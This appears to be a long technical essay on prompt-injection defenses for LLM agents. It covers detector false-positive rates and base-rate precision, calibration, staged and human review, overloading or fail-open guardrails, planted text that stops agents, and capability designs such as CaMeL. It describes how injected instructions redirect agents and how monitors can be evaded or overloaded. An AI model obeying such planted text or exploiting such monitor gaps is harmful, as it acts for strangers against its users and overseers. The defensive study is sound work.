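Some trained detectors have performed well. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, both built for untrusted content that reaches agents, caught more than 70% of the injections on both agent benchmarks and flagged less than 1% of the clean outputs at their default thresholds. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model, released in 2025, came close to these results on AgentDojo but fell further behind on τ-bench. Neither Horizon-Labs nor Wolf Defender has yet faced a published test by attackers trying to defeat it specifically. An operator can apply Liu's method by replaying the application's own tool calls, counting the tasks that false alarms would stop, and checking what data the detector was trained on.

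Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have faced such attackers. The company invited outsiders to break them through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and bug bounties, which pay for each vulnerability found. An early prototype held up well in more than 3,000 hours of attempts but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Akinrele and Gowda cite this trade-off as a reason not to judge a filter by robustness alone. Anthropic later reduced the false alarms and used the testers' discoveries to redesign the system. Testers of the latest version found only one serious vulnerability.

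That is much better evidence than a score on a fixed benchmark, and it shows that a learned defense can withstand adaptive attackers for a considerable time. But the system has a narrower job than a general injection filter. It looks for help with a few kinds of weapon, and a request for such help is harmful whoever wrote it, whereas an instruction in an email may be harmful or not depending on what the user asked for. Sommer and Paxson had advised developers of learning detectors to pick a narrow, well-defined target for much the same reason. Anthropic's system also reads the model's answers and internal activations, so its results don't show how well a filter would do with only the input.

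## False alarms when attacks are rare

Liu compared detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a filter with that rate raises about ten false alarms for every attack it could catch. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack therefore depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Stefan Axelsson worked this out for intrusion detection in 1999, and his argument applies unchanged to language-model filters because it depends only on error rates and the base rate.

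### From error rates to precision

Suppose a filter receives *N* inputs and a share *p* of them are attacks. It flags TPR × *Np* attacks and FPR × *N*(1 − *p*) harmless inputs. Precision is the number of flagged attacks divided by the number of all alarms. *N* cancels, which leaves

precision = TPR·*p* / (TPR·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*))

This is Bayes' rule. It converts the probability of an alarm given an attack, which a laboratory test can measure, into the probability of an attack given an alarm, which the operator needs. People who confuse the two and ignore *p* commit the base-rate fallacy.

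Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Among a million people, the test comes back positive for 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also for 9,999 who are healthy.

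### A million audit records a day

Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines log what users and programs do, writing about 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated that each affects ten records, so *p* is 20 / 1,000,000, or 0.00002. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

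If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real even if it never misses an intrusion.

The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged to give the number of real alarms for each false one:

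real alarms / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Raising TPR from 70% to its maximum of 100% multiplies this ratio by only 1.43, but FPR can differ by a factor of a thousand between detectors. Axelsson therefore concluded that the false-positive rate limits how useful a detector can be.

An operator learns very little from the absence of an alarm. At this site, an event without an alarm has at least a 99.998% chance of being harmless, but that would also be true with the detector switched off.

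Axelsson assumed that the site had one security officer, who also had other duties. He found no experiments on how many false alarms such a person would tolerate, so he turned to research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. He therefore set the requirement at about one false alarm per 100,000 events.

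In 1999, Axelsson doubted that even signature systems could achieve a low enough false-positive rate. His expanded 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared more test results. The best system in the DARPA evaluation came close to the required rate, while the anomaly detectors he plotted had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The DARPA result is weak evidence, given McHugh's objection to the simulated traffic.

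Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was a guess. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records, while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

### The same calculation for prompt injection

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) makes this calculation for prompt injection detectors. Its main collection of 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them injections, is divided into training, validation and test sets. Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a prompt in the same set, so that a detector couldn't score well just because it had trained on a near-copy. Separate stress sets contain harmless prompts that resemble attacks, attacks with disguised spelling, text from fields such as law and medicine, and prompts in unfamiliar formats. Published checksums for the sets let anyone detect later changes.

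They trained three detectors themselves, repeating the training with five random seeds, and also tested four published ones. Their best detector was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model that ProtectAI's classifier also uses. It reached an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test set. The table shows how its precision would change with the base rate, along with that of a detector based on DistilBERT, another small model:

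| Share of inputs that are attacks | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

The detectors and their thresholds are the same in every row. Solving the precision formula for the error rates shows this:

FPR / TPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision

For DeBERTa, the top row gives a ratio of false-positive rate to detection rate of (1/9) × (0.107/0.893), or about 1.3%, and the other two rows give the same result. The detector catches nearly all the attacks in this test, so its false-positive rate is also about 1.3%. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were attacks, it would raise roughly 1,300 false alarms. For half its alarms to be real at that base rate, the ratio would have to be about 0.1%, a thirteenth of what it is now.

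Shire and Kim call one attack in a thousand realistic, but they did not measure the base rate in any application. The 1.3% may not hold elsewhere, partly because a language model had rewritten the harmless prompts in the main collection.

### Harmless questions about security

The false-positive rate also depends on what users ask about. Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related topics from public collections of conversations and instructions. They wrote another 600 to resemble attacks. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on all but one.

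The DeBERTa detector flagged 31.4% of the prompts from public collections and 48.1% of those written for the test. Security vocabulary alone seems to explain some of these errors. A list of suspicious patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts. A simpler word-based detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking.

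Published detectors varied widely. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 8.3% of the public prompts and caught 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test set. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 10.2% and caught 36.9%. DeBERTa-PI flagged 82.5% of the public prompts.

Raising the threshold would not solve the problem for Shire and Kim's detector. In one training run, about a third of the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9 and most of the rest scored below 0.1. Even at the most favorable threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the detector wrongly flagged 22.6% of the public prompts on average.

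More training data helped only with prompts like those in the new data. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples, the detector flagged only 0.1% of the prompts they had written for the test, which resembled the added examples, but it still flagged 31.0% of the public ones. This fits Liu's finding that detectors work best on inputs like those they trained on.

A stress test can show how sensitive an application's false-positive rate is to its mix of users, although it does not estimate the rate for an ordinary application. If 5% of harmless inputs resembled the public security prompts, the overall rate would be 0.95 × 1.3% + 0.05 × 31.4%, or about 2.8%. With one attack in a thousand inputs, precision would fall from 7% to about 3.4%. The same people would also get most of the errors, so a security team might have a third of its questions blocked while other users noticed nothing.

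### Setting the threshold by its false alarms

Many classifiers flag a text if its score exceeds 0.5, which treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, instead chose a false-positive rate first and then looked for the threshold that produced it. Their main detector is a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters. The table shows what it caught at four such rates, and the precision that the formula gives if one input in a thousand is an attack:

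| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 49% |

For even about half of its alarms to be real, the detector has to miss more than half the attacks. Earlier detectors did much worse. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of the attacks.

Jacob and colleagues also found that AUROC can rank detectors wrongly for this purpose. Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 12.8% of the attacks, while InjecGuard caught 20.4%. AUROC summarizes performance over every threshold, including many at which a detector would be unusable because it blocks too much harmless text.

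The figures for the lowest false-positive rates are uncertain. The test had about 24,000 inputs in all, so at a rate of 0.05%, no more than a dozen harmless inputs determine the threshold. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the test data, and wrote that they should have used separate validation data.

They also distinguish between a developer who filters requests from one application and a model provider who filters everything. Ordinary chat requests contain hardly any prompt injections in their sense, because users rarely attack themselves. Suppose an application handles 1,000 documents, one of which contains an attack. If the provider's filter also checks 9,000 chat messages, the base rate falls to one in 10,000, and the same false-positive rate produces ten times as many false alarms. An operator can avoid some of these false alarms by checking only text that an attacker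 could have written, but not if users may be attackers.

Jacob and colleagues reduced false alarms on chat messages by including them in the training data. But at their strictest threshold, this lowered the share of attacks caught in application data from 70.9% to 53.7%.

### Scores that look like probabilities

A detector is calibrated if each score matches the fraction of inputs with that score that are attacks. For example, 90% of the inputs that score 0.9 should be attacks. A detector calibrated at one base rate is generally not calibrated at another.

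Suppose a detector is calibrated on data in which half the inputs are attacks, and it gives a text a score of 0.99. In that data, the odds that such a text is an attack are 99 to 1. If only one input in a thousand is an attack in use, and the attacks and harmless inputs are otherwise like those in the data, the odds fall to 99 × (1/999), which is a probability of about 9%.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested whether better-calibrated scores lead to better decisions. They compared both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, a GPT-5.5 judge, and Jev, a model that its developer trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities. They also applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that computes

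*p*_calibrated = σ(*z* / *T*)

where *z* is the detector's original score before its conversion to a probability, and *T* is a constant fitted on separate data. A *T* above 1 makes the scores less extreme.

Temperature scaling improved Prompt Guard 2's calibration but did not change which attacks it caught at a threshold of 0.5, because scaling never moves a score across that threshold. The larger model missed 93.2% of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average score of 0.011 before scaling. Jev's probabilities were not consistently better than Prompt Guard 2's scaled scores. None of the four systems caught more than 12.5% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

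Most of the attacks came from BIPIA, and Prompt Guard 2 had also done poorly on BIPIA in Liu's study, so another collection of attacks might give different rates. Shire and Kim got a similar result for calibration with their own detectors. Temperature scaling halved the calibration error but did not change the number of false alarms on harmless security prompts.

### Many checks in one task

The risk that a false alarm stops an agent's task grows with the number of tool outputs, just as it does with the number of segments in a long document. If a harmless task requires *n* checks and the filter's errors are independent, the filter stops the task with probability

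1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

| False-positive rate per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

If harmless tasks need 100 checks each, the filter can wrongly flag only about one output in 10,000 if it is to stop no more than 1% of those tasks. A longer task does not make the filter correspondingly better at catching attacks, because it has only one chance to detect an injection planted in a single output.

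Liu's measurements can be used to check the formula. The clean AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 outputs each, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs. The formula gives 1 − 0.699³·⁵, or about 71% of tasks stopped, and Liu measured 69.1%. PIGuard flagged outputs at almost the same rate, so the formula again gives about 71%, but Liu measured 59.8%, probably because more of PIGuard's false alarms fell within the same tasks.

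Clustered errors interrupt fewer tasks, but they are harder for a user to get around. If a filter always flags the message that confirms a new password, every task that changes a password will fail, no matter how often the user retries.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm from a passive NIDS takes up an analyst's time, while one from a blocking filter stops a user's work. Shire and Kim point out that users can sometimes get past a model's own refusal by rephrasing or further explaining the request, but a prompt that the filter blocks never reaches the model.

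Low precision therefore causes different problems for intrusion detection and LLM input filtering. Analysts who see too many false alarms begin to ignore alarms and miss real attacks. An automatic filter blocks the same share of attacks however many of its alarms are false, but each false alarm blocks a legitimate user's request.

Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on how much harm an attack would do. At a precision of 7%, the filter blocks about 13 harmless inputs for every attack it stops. For illustration, Lan and colleagues count a blocked harmless input as 1 unit of harm and a missed attack as 100. By these figures, the filter prevents 100 units of harm for every 13 it causes. If a missed attack were only five times as harmful as a blocked harmless input, the same filter would do more harm than good. A company protecting customer records could therefore reasonably set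 a different threshold for the same detector than a company that only wants to keep a chatbot on topic.

### Refusal rates at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points with the first version of the classifiers, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's free and paying users. That is about 19 more refused conversations, and Anthropic said in its announcement of that version that the increase was not statistically significant.

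Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor in a shadow deployment, where it classified real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, but did not act on the results. The successor flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or one in 2,000.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the first figure is an increase in refusals over a small sample of conversations, and the second is the share of individual queries refused. When Cunningham and colleagues compared systems by the share of production queries refused, the older design refused 0.073%, so the drop on that measure was about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they took much more computation, and testers found vulnerabilities in them at a higher rate.

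Anthropic's announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the refusal rate on all queries, which may include real attacks. Either way, false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic, a far lower rate than for most of the injection detectors discussed here. Precision could still be low, because requests for help with weapons are presumably very rare. If one query in 100,000 were a real attack, at most 2% of refusals would be correct.

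### Staged checks and human review

A staged system can reduce false alarms by using a first check that takes little compute to choose which inputs a more careful second check examines. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks. The first check escalates 5.5% of the inputs, the same share as Anthropic's probe, and catches 95 of the attacks. The second check then receives 5,500 inputs, and the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1.7%. If the second check flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless inputs it receives, it blocks about 90 attacks and 54 harmless inputs, for a precision above 60%.

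This works only if the careful check can recognize harmless inputs that the first check flagged. If the same security vocabulary causes false alarms in both, the careful check might flag 10% of the harmless inputs it receives, and precision would fall to about 14%. Anthropic's system refuses fewer than 1% of the exchanges its probe escalates, which suggests that the lower rate is achievable for a narrow task. Anthropic's probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, which may help.

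An attack that the quick first check misses never reaches the more careful second check, so the first check needs a low threshold. In an earlier design with two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the smaller classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger one. These alarms didn't themselves cause refusals, because the larger classifier made the final decision.

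Lan and colleagues tested a different arrangement where the detector allows or blocks inputs when it is confident and defers uncertain ones to the GPT-5.5 judge. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to defer more than 91.8% of inputs, and it still blocked between 41% and 46% of the harmless ones. The detectors gave many attacks very low scores, so the system treated those attacks as clearly safe and deferred them only when it was also deferring most other inputs.

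The judge was also a poor reviewer at the threshold the researchers chose. They set the threshold to avoid missing attacks, and the judge flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in the data they used to choose it. As the system deferred more inputs to the judge, its results approached those of the judge alone. The test data were 88% attacks, so these figures do not predict how many inputs an ordinary application would defer. They do show that deferring a decision helps only if the reviewer makes better decisions than the detector.

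A person may judge better than a model but can review far fewer inputs. If an application receives a million inputs a day and one in a thousand is an attack, Shire and Kim's best detector would raise about 14,000 alarms a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alarm can handle 240 in eight hours, so the company would need about 60 reviewers. They would see roughly 13 harmless inputs for every attack, and Axelsson expected most operators to have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. Reviewers who have learned that most alarms are false may start approving inputs without reading them closely, which would let some attacks the detector caught reach the model.

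## When the filter fails: overload, automatic blocking and limits on what an agent can do

A monitor that runs out of processing time or memory lets attacks through, as reviewers do when they are too tired to pay attention. An attacker can deliberately cause the monitor to run out.

### Why a passive monitor fails open

Ptacek and Newsham distinguish two ways a security device can fail. A fail-open device stops protecting the network but leaves it running, while a fail-closed device blocks all traffic. A good firewall, which controls what traffic may enter a network, fails closed, because otherwise an attacker could bypass it by crashing it.

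A passive monitor can't fail closed, because traffic doesn't pass through it. The network keeps running when the monitor stops, so an attacker who has crashed or overloaded the monitor can then attack the other machines unobserved.

The monitor is also easier to overload than the machines it watches. A web server processes only the packets addressed to it, but the monitor has to track what every machine on the network does with its traffic. It even reads packets addressed to machines that don't exist. Ptacek and Newsham list four resources that can run out: processor time, memory, disk space for logs, and the capacity of the network connection.

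### Rules that take too long to check

An attacker can sometimes overload a monitor with little traffic. Smith, Estan and Jha (2006) showed in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* that a few packets were enough if they made a single Snort rule extremely slow to check.

A Snort rule can contain several tests, and a later test may have to start where an earlier one matched. If the later test fails, Snort goes back to the next place where the earlier test matches and tries again. This takes little time on ordinary traffic, which has few such places. But if three tests can each match in ten places, Snort may have to try 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations before finding that the rule doesn't match. In the worst case, the work grows in proportion to *n*ᵏ, where *n* is the length of the data and *k* is the number of tests that can match in many places. Reassembly adds to the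 work by making the data longer. For one rule, joining two packets doubled *n* and made the check take almost 16 times as long.

Smith and colleagues examined more than 3,800 rules and found that about 8% had this weakness to some degree. The slowest check took 1.5 million times as long as the average for ordinary traffic.

They then tested a live copy of Snort by sending 300 known exploits over five minutes, along with ordinary background traffic. Snort normally detected all 300, but it detected none when they also sent one slow-to-process packet every three seconds. The attack used only 4 kilobits per second, and high processor use was almost the only sign of trouble.

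Their repair uses memoization, which means storing results to avoid recomputing them. Snort records each test and the position from which it tried that test, then skips any attempt that has already failed, because it would fail again. The work then grows at most in proportion to *n*² for any rule. In a small example, memoization reduced the number of tests from 43 to 13, and two further shortcuts reduced it to 5. With the repair, all the slow checks the researchers measured took less than nine times the average, and Snort again detected all 300 exploits. Snort's developers adopted the repair.

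Other researchers had proposed stopping any check that took too long, or restarting the monitor. Smith and colleagues point out that either approach would cause periodic gaps in detection, though it would keep the monitor running. Memoization avoids these gaps because it doesn't change which traffic the rules match.

### Overloading a language-model filter

An LLM filter is less exposed to overload than a network monitor because it often handles the traffic of a single application and can be much smaller than the model it protects. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, so it needs about 172 million operations per token, or about 1% of what a model with eight billion parameters needs.

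A trained classifier's workload is also predictable, because it does nearly the same computation on any 512 tokens, regardless of their content. Its average and worst cases therefore hardly differ. An attacker can still send many long inputs, but the application can limit how much each user submits and how much text an agent retrieves.

Other kinds of filter are less predictable. Smith and colleagues cite Crosby and Wallach, who had earlier found similar backtracking problems in common regular expression libraries. A string filter that uses such a library can have the same weakness as Snort.

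A judge that reasons before it answers may write a few words about one input and several pages about another. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that attacks on LLM-based guardrails increased delays by up to 148 times, and that guardrails set to fail open then stopped protecting the agent.

Memoization doesn't help much here, because a long chain of reasoning doesn't repeat the same computation. The operator can limit the judge's time or the number of tokens it writes, but this creates the same gaps as stopping Snort's slow checks. A judge that reaches the limit may not return a verdict, as Leong's tests of reasoning models showed.

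When the filter fails, the application must either let the text through or block it. A filter in the text's path gives the operator this choice, which a passive monitor does not. A programmer may make the choice without noticing, for example by writing code that logs the filter's error and continues.

If a filter fails closed, the whole application stops when the filter does, so anyone who can overload the filter can shut down the service. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that makes payments but excessive for a chatbot that recommends recipes. While the filter is unavailable, an agent could continue to search and answer questions but wait until the filter recovers before sending, buying or deleting anything. Another option is to fall back on a small classifier with a predictable running time.

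When several applications use the same filter, an outage can affect all of them. Separate limits for each user and document prevent one slow input from using up everyone's capacity. The operator should count timeouts as well as alarms, since a sudden rise in timeouts may be the only sign of an attack.

### Forged attacks and automatic blocking

A monitor that works normally can also cause an outage if it responds automatically to alarms. The makers of many products that Ptacek and Newsham tested advertised the ability to block an attacker's address by changing a router's filters.

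A sender can write any source address on a packet, so an attacker could forge an attack that appeared to come from an important machine, such as the server that translates website names into network addresses. The monitor would then cut off that server, and people on the network could no longer find websites by name.

A monitor can do more damage by changing a router's filters than by closing one suspicious connection, because the filter blocks all traffic from the source address. A router can also hold only a limited number of filter entries, so an attacker could use them all up with fake attacks and leave no room to block real ones.

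Ptacek and Newsham advised operators not to respond automatically to attacks that are easy to forge. They also suggested giving the monitor a list of machines it must never block, a feature that none of the tested products seemed to support. But an attacker who can forge an address on that list can avoid the countermeasures.

### Planted text that stops an agent

Similar attacks are possible against LLM filters. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that attackers could exploit a safeguard's false positives to block legitimate requests.

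An attacker can stop an agent's task even when the filter works correctly. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare reviews of a vacuum cleaner, and someone has planted a well-known injection in one review. The agent's model might have ignored the injection, but the filter flags it and stops the task. A lower false-positive rate wouldn't help, because this is a true positive. If the filter catches 95% of such injections, the planted text stops 95% of the tasks in which an agent reads it.

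The attacker doesn't have to forge an address either, since the text really is on a page that the user asked the agent to read. The user suffers for something a stranger wrote, especially if the operator suspends accounts after repeated alarms. Alarms about tool output should therefore count against the source of the text, not the user. Even then, an operator should hesitate to block an entire website because of one comment on it.

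The least disruptive response is to drop the flagged passage and continue. This works well if the filter removes only a small part of the text. If the filter discards a whole page because of one planted comment, anyone who can post a comment can hide that page from the agent. The agent should tell the user that it left something out, because a missing passage can change the answer.

Another response is to ask a person to approve the action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. The agent will interrupt people less if it asks only before actions with serious consequences. A question about a specific action, such as "Send this file to an address found on a web page?", is also easier to answer than whether a paragraph looks suspicious.

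Stopping the task is the safest response when the next action is irreversible and nobody is available to check it. But it also gives the most power to someone who wants to disrupt the agent, so it makes little sense as the default for every alarm.

An operator can also let the agent continue with fewer permissions. After an alarm, the agent could finish comparing the vacuum cleaners but couldn't buy one or send email until the user starts a new task. The planted text then can't cause an unauthorized purchase or prevent the comparison.

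### Detection as one layer

Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage from attacks the filter misses. Network security relies on the same idea. Ptacek and Newsham describe intrusion detection as a complement to other security measures, and their results show why it can't replace them.

Each measure deals with a different problem. A patch removes a bug, so exploits for it no longer work, whether or not a monitor detects them. Software on the end system can observe effects that a network monitor can only infer. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading or altering a connection, but it also hides the contents from the monitor unless the operator lets it decrypt them. Restricted privileges limit what an intruder gains. If the program that runs a website has no access to payroll records, an attacker who takes over that program still can't read them directly.

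*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) similarly argues for combining several kinds of defense, because it found none consistently effective for agents. Of the 92 defense papers it classified, 53% used a language model as a monitor, 33% limited the agent's capabilities, and 32% filtered or cleaned inputs. Many papers fell into more than one category.

An operator can patch a web server, but nobody has a patch that stops a language model from following instructions in text it should treat as data. Defenses against prompt injection therefore have to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

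### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C bases his advice on an older kind of flaw called a confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using permissions that they don't have themselves. For example, a printing service might be able to write to any file on a computer. A user who isn't allowed to change the payroll file could tell the service to save a printout there, and the service would overwrite the file.

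An agent can be a deputy in the same sense. A stranger who sends an email has no permission to forward the recipient's messages, but the recipient's agent does. If the agent follows an instruction in the stranger's email, it uses its permissions on the stranger's behalf. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also groups prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks.

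The programmer can fix the printing service by having it check whether the user has permission to write to the file. An agent has no equally reliable check, because its model processes the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a complete fix. He writes that if an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

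To estimate the possible impact, developers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C recommends restricting the agent's actions with deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary program code, rather than relying only on trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should fall to that person's level. An agent that reads email from strangers should have only the tools its operator would let a stranger use. The rule is easy to apply to a program that sorts incoming mail into folders, but much harder to apply to a personal assistant, whose users want it to read a stranger's email and act on it.

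### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) is a 2025 design from Google and ETH Zurich that lets an agent act on outside text without letting that text choose the actions. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two language models (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads outside text. The quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads that text and stores its results in variables that the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading them.

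In this design, planted text can still change the data the agent uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Anna a report and says that her address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return a different one. The agent would then follow the right plan but send the report to the wrong person.

CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python. A simplified program for this request might read:

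```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Anna's address", notes)
report = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines of the program before anything opens the notes. A special interpreter then runs the program and labels each value. Other people can edit the notes, so the interpreter labels `notes` as untrusted. The program computes `address` from `notes`, so `address` is untrusted too.

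Before the interpreter runs `send_email`, it checks a security policy. The policy might let the agent send the report to people the user already trusts, but require it to ask the user before sending it to anyone else. The labels, called capabilities in CaMeL, can also record who may read a value, so that a policy can keep private data from everyone else.

Suppose the notes contain an instruction to delete the user's files. The privileged model never reads it, and the program has no line that deletes anything. If the planted text changes Anna's address instead, the policy check can catch the change. Neither protection depends on recognizing the text as an attack.

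CaMeL separates an agent's commands from its data by putting the commands in a program, where a strict grammar distinguishes them from the data. This kind of separation also protects databases from SQL injection.

Even with this protection, planted text can change a summary of the notes that the program emails. Somebody also has to write the security policies and keep them up to date, which worries Willison because many people find permissions hard to understand.

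### The cost in completed tasks

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested CaMeL and other defenses on AgentDojo with 15 openly available models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows averages over all the models for four of the setups:

| Defense | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 (16.7%) | 28,000 |
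| Progent | 43.8% | 676 (4.9%) | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 (0.1%) | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. One model accounted for 17 of the 20 successful attacks.

Much of the cost came from programs that didn't run. With eight of the models, the agent failed to produce a working program in more than 15% of attempts, and with one model it failed in 68%. Small models often made syntax or formatting mistakes, and each repair used more tokens.

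Xu and colleagues use the terms "fail open" and "fail closed" for the effects of such mistakes. In Progent, the agent's model writes a policy on which tool calls to allow. A mistake in that policy can let an attack through, so the defense fails open. In CaMeL, the model writes the program that the agent runs. A mistake in that program usually stops the agent from finishing the task, so the defense fails closed.

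CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, uses ordinary code instead of the model to write the policy. The code uses the tool descriptions to identify the details that determine whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. The agent commits to its actions before it reads any tool output, and each action goes ahead only if those details appear in the user's request or the user confirms them. CapLite would therefore ask before sending Anna's report, because her address is only in the notes. Every such question counted as a failure in the tests, but questions accounted for only 8% to 12% of the failed tasks. Planning mistakes caused many more.

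These completion rates probably overstate how much CaMeL hinders stronger models, which write code more reliably. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where agents delegate tasks to other agents. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced this to 0.2%, but one agent could still pass outside text to another as part of an instruction. A new version that sends instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to 0.0%. It also lowered the share of tasks completed, but the drop tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

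Better models can't recover all of the lost performance, because some tasks are hard to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks before it has seen the screen. Its programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models. Planted text can't add a step to such a plan, but a misleading screen can still make the agent take the wrong branch.

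*AgentDyn* (2026) tested other defenses on tasks that change as the agent works. An undefended agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model, completed about half of its tasks under attack on both AgentDojo and the new benchmark. Most defended agents also completed more than half on AgentDojo. On the new benchmark, all the defended GPT-4o agents did much worse than the undefended one, and most of them blocked too much. A defense that seems to leave an agent useful on predictable tasks can therefore keep it from completing many tasks in an application where it has to change its plans.

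### Design patterns for narrower agents

Many applications don't need an agent that can do everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that give up some flexibility in return for protection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
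| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside text | Planted text can change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still produce a false answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text | Planted text can falsify the information that the second model returns |
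| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | The program has to anticipate what the agent will encounter |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer may ignore details in the user's request |

The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that searches a folder for invoices. A model reads each file separately and answers only whether that file is an invoice. An instruction planted in a file can get that file wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files or change what the agent does with them.

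Coding agents are a harder case because they need to read documentation and other people's code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert this material into a strict description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This leaves little room for an instruction, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

They also recommend running every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the tools and network access it needs. They say an agent should never have more access than its user, and ideally should have less. These precautions limit the damage from ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

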